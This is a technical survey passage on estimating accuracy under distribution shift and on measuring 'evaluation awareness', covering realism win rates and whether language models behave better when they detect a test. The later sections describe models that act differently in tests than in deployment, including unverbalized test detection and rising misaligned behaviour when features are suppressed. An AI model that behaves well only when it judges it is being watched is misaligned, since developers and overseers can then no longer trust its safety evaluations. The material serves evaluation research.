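The task model's outputs can also give a direct estimate of its accuracy. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence on the target data. Difference of confidence instead uses the change in this average from source to target. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error, then estimates the target error as the share of target examples below the same threshold. Confidence optimal transport (COT) computes the Wasserstein distance between the model's predictions on the target and the source labels.

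All of these methods assume that confidence is related to correctness in the same way on source and target data. This assumption often fails because models tend to remain confident on unfamiliar inputs, which leads the methods to overestimate accuracy and can hide a harmful shift. COT also assumes that label proportions stay about the same. The average source probability needs neither assumption, because it doesn't predict accuracy.

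Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compared these estimates on 11 collections of images. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* repeats the comparison on a partly different set of images. The middle column gives the share of safe estimates, those at least as high as the true error. Rosenfeld and Garg's figures are for ordinary training, without adversarial alignment of the features.

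| Estimate | Mean error in 2023, points | On the safe side in 2023 | Mean error in 2026, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% | 12.3 |
| Difference of confidence | 10.6 | 17% | 12.7 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| COT | 7.0 | 26% | 7.7 |

Even the better methods overestimated accuracy in more than 70% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that the overestimates grew as the true accuracy fell.

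In the 2026 comparison, a version of importance weighting was off by 13.8 points, worse than all the confidence methods. The best existing method, a variant of COT with a threshold, was off by 6.7 points, and the paper's own method, FRAP, by 6.5. FRAP blends the task model's predictions with those of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and measures how well the task model agrees with the blend. Using a similar network, SigLIP, instead of CLIP, with a fixed scaling of its scores, reduced the error to 5.7 points.

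The second network seems to contribute less than one might expect. When the researchers replaced its predictions with random ones, FRAP was still off by only 8.1 points, slightly better than ATC, so much of its accuracy must come from the task model's own scores and a threshold set on labelled source data. FRAP also fails where the second network is weak. On handwritten digits, it was off by 12.4 points with CLIP, while average confidence was off by only 2. CLIP and SigLIP are small by current standards, so a stronger second network might help more.

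Confidence also did well in an additional experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which used TabPFN with one fixed learning rate. They combined CALD with a second test that raises an alarm only when the model's confidence drops. Requiring both alarms increased the share of harmless shifts that correctly raised no alarm from 50% to 83%, and reduced the share of harmful shifts detected from 80% to 77%. On its own, the confidence test averaged 76% and 97% on these two measures, which is arguably a better balance. The confidence test did worst on the bank data, where confidence collapsed although accuracy fell by only 4.4 points. If a model stayed overconfident under a harmful shift, the test would suppress a real alarm.

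### Disagreement between models

Another approach, Detectron, introduced by Ginsberg and colleagues in 2023, tests how wrong the task model could be on the target, given the source data. It trains further models, called critics, to fit the source data but disagree with the task model on the target. If critics can be trained to disagree much more on the target than on fresh source data, then the source data don't determine the right answers on the target, and Detectron reports a harmful shift.

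Rosenfeld and Garg turned the same idea into a bound on the target error. Their single critic has the same job as the second classifier in Kuroki and colleagues' source-guided discrepancy, with the task model as the classifier to contradict. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's rate of disagreement on the target minus its rate on the source. With probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ source error + disagreement discrepancy + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ)/(2nm)),

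where n and m are the numbers of held-out source and target examples. With 5,000 of each and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.04. The corresponding term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound was 9.7, because that bound has to hold for every classifier in a class, whereas this one concerns one task model and one critic.

The bound holds only if the true labels don't produce a larger discrepancy than the critic does. This condition can't be checked without target labels, but it can be tested on past shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg showed that it held, with high probability, for more than half of their datasets, and they could not show that it failed for any of them.

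If the critic could be any function, it would disagree with the task model wherever inputs are more common in the target. The discrepancy would then equal the total variation distance, and the method would be just another domain classifier. In the length example, the critic would disagree on short reviews, giving a discrepancy of 0.3 and an error bound of 41.5%, when the true error is 19%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use linear critics that receive only the task model's output scores. Such a critic can't use a tag like the one in Elsahar and Gallé's experiment, provided the tag doesn't affect those scores.

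With these critics, the bound held in 99% of cases with ordinary training. On average it was 14.9 points away from the true error, about twice as far as ATC or COT. Omitting the sampling term reduced this gap to 8.9 points, but the bound then held in only 76% of cases. For networks trained to make the domains inseparable, the full bound held in only 75% of cases. When the features are perfectly aligned, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, every critic disagrees with the classifier equally often on source and target data, so the discrepancy is 0 whatever the target error. The bound also misses shifts that change only the labelling rule.

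The critic must also come close to the largest possible disagreement, but the usual ways of training it can fail to achieve this. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that with more than two classes, the training losses used by Detectron and by Rosenfeld and Garg can both be minimised without maximising disagreement.

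Detectron's loss rewards the critic for spreading probability over all the labels that the task model did not choose. Suppose there are ten classes, source and target count equally, and an input is five times as common in the target as in the source. The critic should disagree with the task model on this input, but the loss is lowest when the critic gives the task model's label a probability of 1/6 and each of the other nine about 0.09. The critic's top label is then still the task model's label. This happens for every input with a source probability between 0.1 and 0.5. A critic that misses these disagreements makes the error bound too low.

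Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that penalises only the probability the critic gives to the task model's label. For each input x, the loss is lowest when this probability equals the source probability s(x), so an ideal critic acts as a domain classifier. They prove that minimising the loss maximises disagreement, but this seems to need an extra condition. With ten labels, if s(x) is 0.4 and the critic splits the remaining 0.6 equally among the other nine, the loss is at its minimum, but the critic's top label is still the task model's. Counting the critic as agreeing only when it gives the task model's label a probability above one half would avoid this problem.

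In practice the new loss did better, finding the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. But with either loss, the bound failed more often than its guarantee allows when δ was small. In a test of Detectron on heart disease data with five levels of severity, the new loss raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.91 with ten target patients and from 0.91 to 0.98 with twenty. The AUC measures how well the method tells shifted samples from unshifted ones, so these results don't show whether it can tell a harmful shift from a harmless one.

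## Telling evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts

Developers test language models before release, partly to find out how often the models would do something harmful, and then rely on them to behave the same way in deployment, when people use them for real. The source data are transcripts of the tests, and the target data are transcripts from deployment. The task model is the language model under test. The domain classifier is usually another language model, or a second copy of the same one, which researchers ask whether a transcript comes from an evaluation. Its estimated probability of "evaluation" serves as the source probability. Researchers don't fit this classifier to the two sets of transcripts, so its estimate depends on what it learned about tests in earlier training.

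### EvalDetectBench

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts for *EvalDetectBench*, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. The evaluations range from graduate-level science questions to coding tasks and requests for harmful advice. The deployment transcripts are mainly coding sessions and chats that users made public.

The benchmark has 20 two-choice questions that a judge can answer about a transcript. Seventeen mention testing directly, such as whether the interaction came from a test suite or a production setting. The other three are indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone. For each judge, Li and colleagues tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the combination with the highest AUC. Each answer counts as 1 for "evaluation" and 0 for "deployment", and the mean over the chosen questions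 is the transcript's probability of "evaluation".

Questions were chosen separately for each judge because a fixed set lowered the AUC by up to 0.08. Judges can also interpret the same evidence differently. One transcript contains a request for a spreadsheet of profits and losses, along with a note that the final message will be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as a clear sign of a test, while GPT-5.4 called the task practical on the grounds that real work gets reviewed too.

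| Judges, older to newer | AUC |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open-weight models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

The newest model from each of the three companies did best, so the models in use at the end of 2026 can probably tell evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts better than the tested models did.

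Part of the separation may come from the format of the transcripts rather than from whether the model is being tested. About 76% of the evaluation transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the deployment transcripts; in the rest, the model works as an agent with tools. Labelling every chat as evaluation and every agent transcript as deployment would give an AUC of 0.60. Some of the labels are also debatable. The deployment set includes 20 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and both sets include transcripts from Real Toxicity Prompts, a collection for testing models.

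### Votes instead of probabilities

The probability of "evaluation" is the share of votes from five questions, so it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. It is not necessarily calibrated.

The averages suggest that judges overestimate the probability that a transcript is an evaluation. In a separate experiment, six judges answered two questions about deployment transcripts, and the mean probability they gave to evaluation was close to 0.5. For an ideal classifier and equal samples, that would mean the evaluation and deployment distributions are identical, yet judges of this kind reach AUCs of 0.76 and above. On evaluation transcripts, the mean for three of the newest judges was above 0.83 on a range of benchmarks. The two means should add up to about 1, but they add up to about 1.3. The comparison is rough because the questions and transcripts differ.

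Li and colleagues prefer AUC because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if a question about testing raises them all equally. They add that this protection is partial, because the question might raise scores more for ambiguous deployment transcripts than for obvious tests.

Anyone with transcripts labelled as evaluation or deployment can recalibrate the votes, giving the two sets equal total weight. The mean recalibrated vote over held-out deployment transcripts is then a proper average source probability, though it may still understate the distance between the two distributions.

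The result would still depend on which models wrote the deployment transcripts. In the six-judge experiment, writer identity explained 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most deployment-like. A developer could therefore change the measured distance by using deployment transcripts from different models, without changing the tests.

Li and colleagues' correction for this moves each deployment score a tenth of the way towards what it would be if a model from the judge's own family had written the transcript. It raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.07 (the table above gives uncorrected values). Some of that gain may be an artefact. The correction changes only deployment scores, and the scores take so few values that many evaluation and deployment transcripts must tie. AUC counts a tie as half a success, so lowering the deployment score even slightly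 turns the tie into a full one. If 6% to 14% of all pairs changed from ties to successes, that would account for the whole gain.

### The realism win rate

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) instead showed a judge one evaluation transcript and one deployment transcript together and asked it to rank them by realism. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the evaluation transcript as more realistic. The rate is 50% if the judge guesses and 0% if it is always right.

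*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to audits, in which one language model plays the user and simulates the tools while the tested model responds. A copy of the tested model acted as the judge and compared each audit with 40 deployment transcripts, 20 from the public chat collection WildChat and 20 from coding sessions by safety researchers. Each tested model had 147 to 149 audits, which gives nearly 6,000 comparisons for each version of the audits, but all the comparisons use the same 40 deployment transcripts.

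They then made the audits more realistic. The auditor drafted four versions of each message, revised each one twice using criticism from a copy of the tested model, and sent the version that the copy rated most like deployment. The win rate rose for all four tested models, from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Since the same model helped choose the messages and judged the result, some of the gain may be specific to that judge. But the tested models also talked less about being tested, according to two other models and one of the researchers, who rated a sample without knowing which version each transcript came from.

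In coding audits, running the tested model inside a real coding tool such as Claude Code raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

The rate also depends on the comparison set and on how much of the transcript the judge reads. Ahlqvist and colleagues started 50 audits from the first messages of real coding sessions. When the judge compared each audit with the original session for the same task, neither method alone brought the rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%. When it compared the same audits with all 50 sessions, the best rates were 33% and 29%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a higher win rate when the judge read only the first message, but no such improvement when it read whole transcripts.

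### From a forced choice to the AUC

If the judge gives every transcript a fixed score and calls the higher-scoring one the evaluation, it is right with a probability equal to the AUC. So

realism win rate = 1 − AUC.

Even if the judge has no fixed scores, its win rate w sets a lower limit on the distance, provided the order of the two transcripts is random. No judge can beat the ideal classifier, so the ideal AUC is at least 1 − w. Combining this with the earlier bound 2·AUC − 1 ≤ 2·TV − TV² gives

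TV ≥ 1 − √(2w).

The table applies both formulas to the audits before and after refinement.

| Tested model | Win rate | AUC, if scores are fixed | Total variation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 0.90 → 0.74 | 0.55 → 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.99 → 0.94 | 0.86 → 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 0.86 → 0.77 | 0.47 → 0.32 |

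The last column needs no calibration, but it can't show that refinement brought the distributions closer together. It gives only a lower bound on the distance between them, which can fall just because the judge got worse at telling the transcripts apart.

Real judges don't behave as if they gave each transcript a fixed score. In *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, Menon tested two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on ten evaluation and ten deployment transcripts. When the judges rated transcripts one at a time, no evaluation transcript had a higher average rating than any deployment transcript, which implies a win rate of 0%. When they compared transcripts in pairs, the win rate was 28% to 45% with Sonnet and 4.4% to 7% with Opus.

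Evaluation transcripts won more often when they came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5. If a judge's only fault were sometimes picking the second transcript regardless of content, its average win rate would fall by half that difference, or about 15 to 22 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Opus 4.5. Order therefore explains much of the discrepancy, but probably not all. Averaging the single ratings over three attempts also removed some noise that remained in the paired choices.

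### What the judge recognises

A judge can separate evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts by features unrelated to whether someone is running a test. In a related task with many transcripts, Kissane and colleagues noticed judges pointing out that an audit was much longer than the real chats. They also paired deployment transcripts with each other, and Sonnet 4.5 usually ranked harmful chats as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A harmful scenario may therefore look like a test however well the auditor simulates the surroundings.

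*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) isolated the effect of format. Devbunova trained linear classifiers on the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from user prompts of similar length. When she rewrote user prompts in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as evaluation. When the training data included both formats in both classes, the figure was 7.2%. The second classifier may still have learned to recognise datasets rather than tests, because its informal "evaluation" examples were all opening lines from one collection of dialogues.

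Prompted judges have the same weakness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models. The best reached an AUC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, but no model exceeded 0.622 on Devbunova's data, which separate format from purpose.

Failure to separate the sets is also poor evidence that they match. Suppose every test used the same unusual folder name. A classifier trained on hundreds of transcripts would find the name and separate the sets perfectly, as a classifier did with the tags in Elsahar and Gallé's experiment. A prompted judge that reads one transcript at a time can't detect that the name distinguishes the sets, so its win rate could be 50% when the ideal average source probability is 0.

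### When the tested model recognises the test

A language model might detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, in which case the separability of evaluation and deployment transcripts would be a cause of the change in behaviour. In sentiment classification, by contrast, any loss of accuracy on kitchen reviews is not caused by the model detecting that they are about kitchens.

Suppose a model misbehaves at the rate c + b(1 − s(x)), where s(x) is its own estimate of the probability that x is an evaluation, and b is how much more often it misbehaves when certain of deployment than when certain of a test. If its estimates are ideal, the mean of 1 − s is 1 − A in deployment and A in evaluations, so

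misbehaviour in deployment − misbehaviour in tests = b(1 − 2A).

If b were 10 percentage points and A were 0.10, the tests would understate misbehaviour by 8 points. If b were zero, the tests would be accurate no matter how easy they were to recognise. The straight line is a simplification because, as Kissane and colleagues suggest, a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it is being tested. It still shows that the error depends on b, and the judges estimate only separability.

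Some experiments suggest that b is above zero. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models mention being evaluated more often and that this inflates their measured safety. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing internal features for fake or suspicious content reduced its remarks about being tested and increased misaligned behaviour. This result is consistent with b being above zero, but suppressing these features could also make a model less cautious in general.

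Other results show little effect or an unclear one. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code, which raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 cheated on its coding tasks did not change significantly. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' study, concerning behaviour rose in three models after refinement and fell in GPT-5.5. Refinement also made the audits longer and their harmful requests subtler, so recognition may not be the reason for either change.

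The direction of the effect may vary too. Across 35 models, Nayan and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 12.2% when the prompt called the situation real, and by a similar amount, to 13.2%, when it said that a grader would assess the answer. When the researchers shifted the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B towards "evaluation", it became more compliant with harmful requests, which is the opposite of the effect people worry about. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* offers a possible explanation. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that a prompt was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the prompt was testing its boundaries. A single b for all tests would average over these opposite reactions.

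Estimating b also requires knowing when a model has recognised a test, and the model's remarks are a poor guide to this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used internal features to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models they studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in tests than in deployment. Replacing parts of the models' reasoning removed every detected remark about testing, but one model still added type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65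 points more often. Because these models were trained to behave differently in tests, the result shows that such a gap can exist without any remarks, but not how often it arises in ordinary models.
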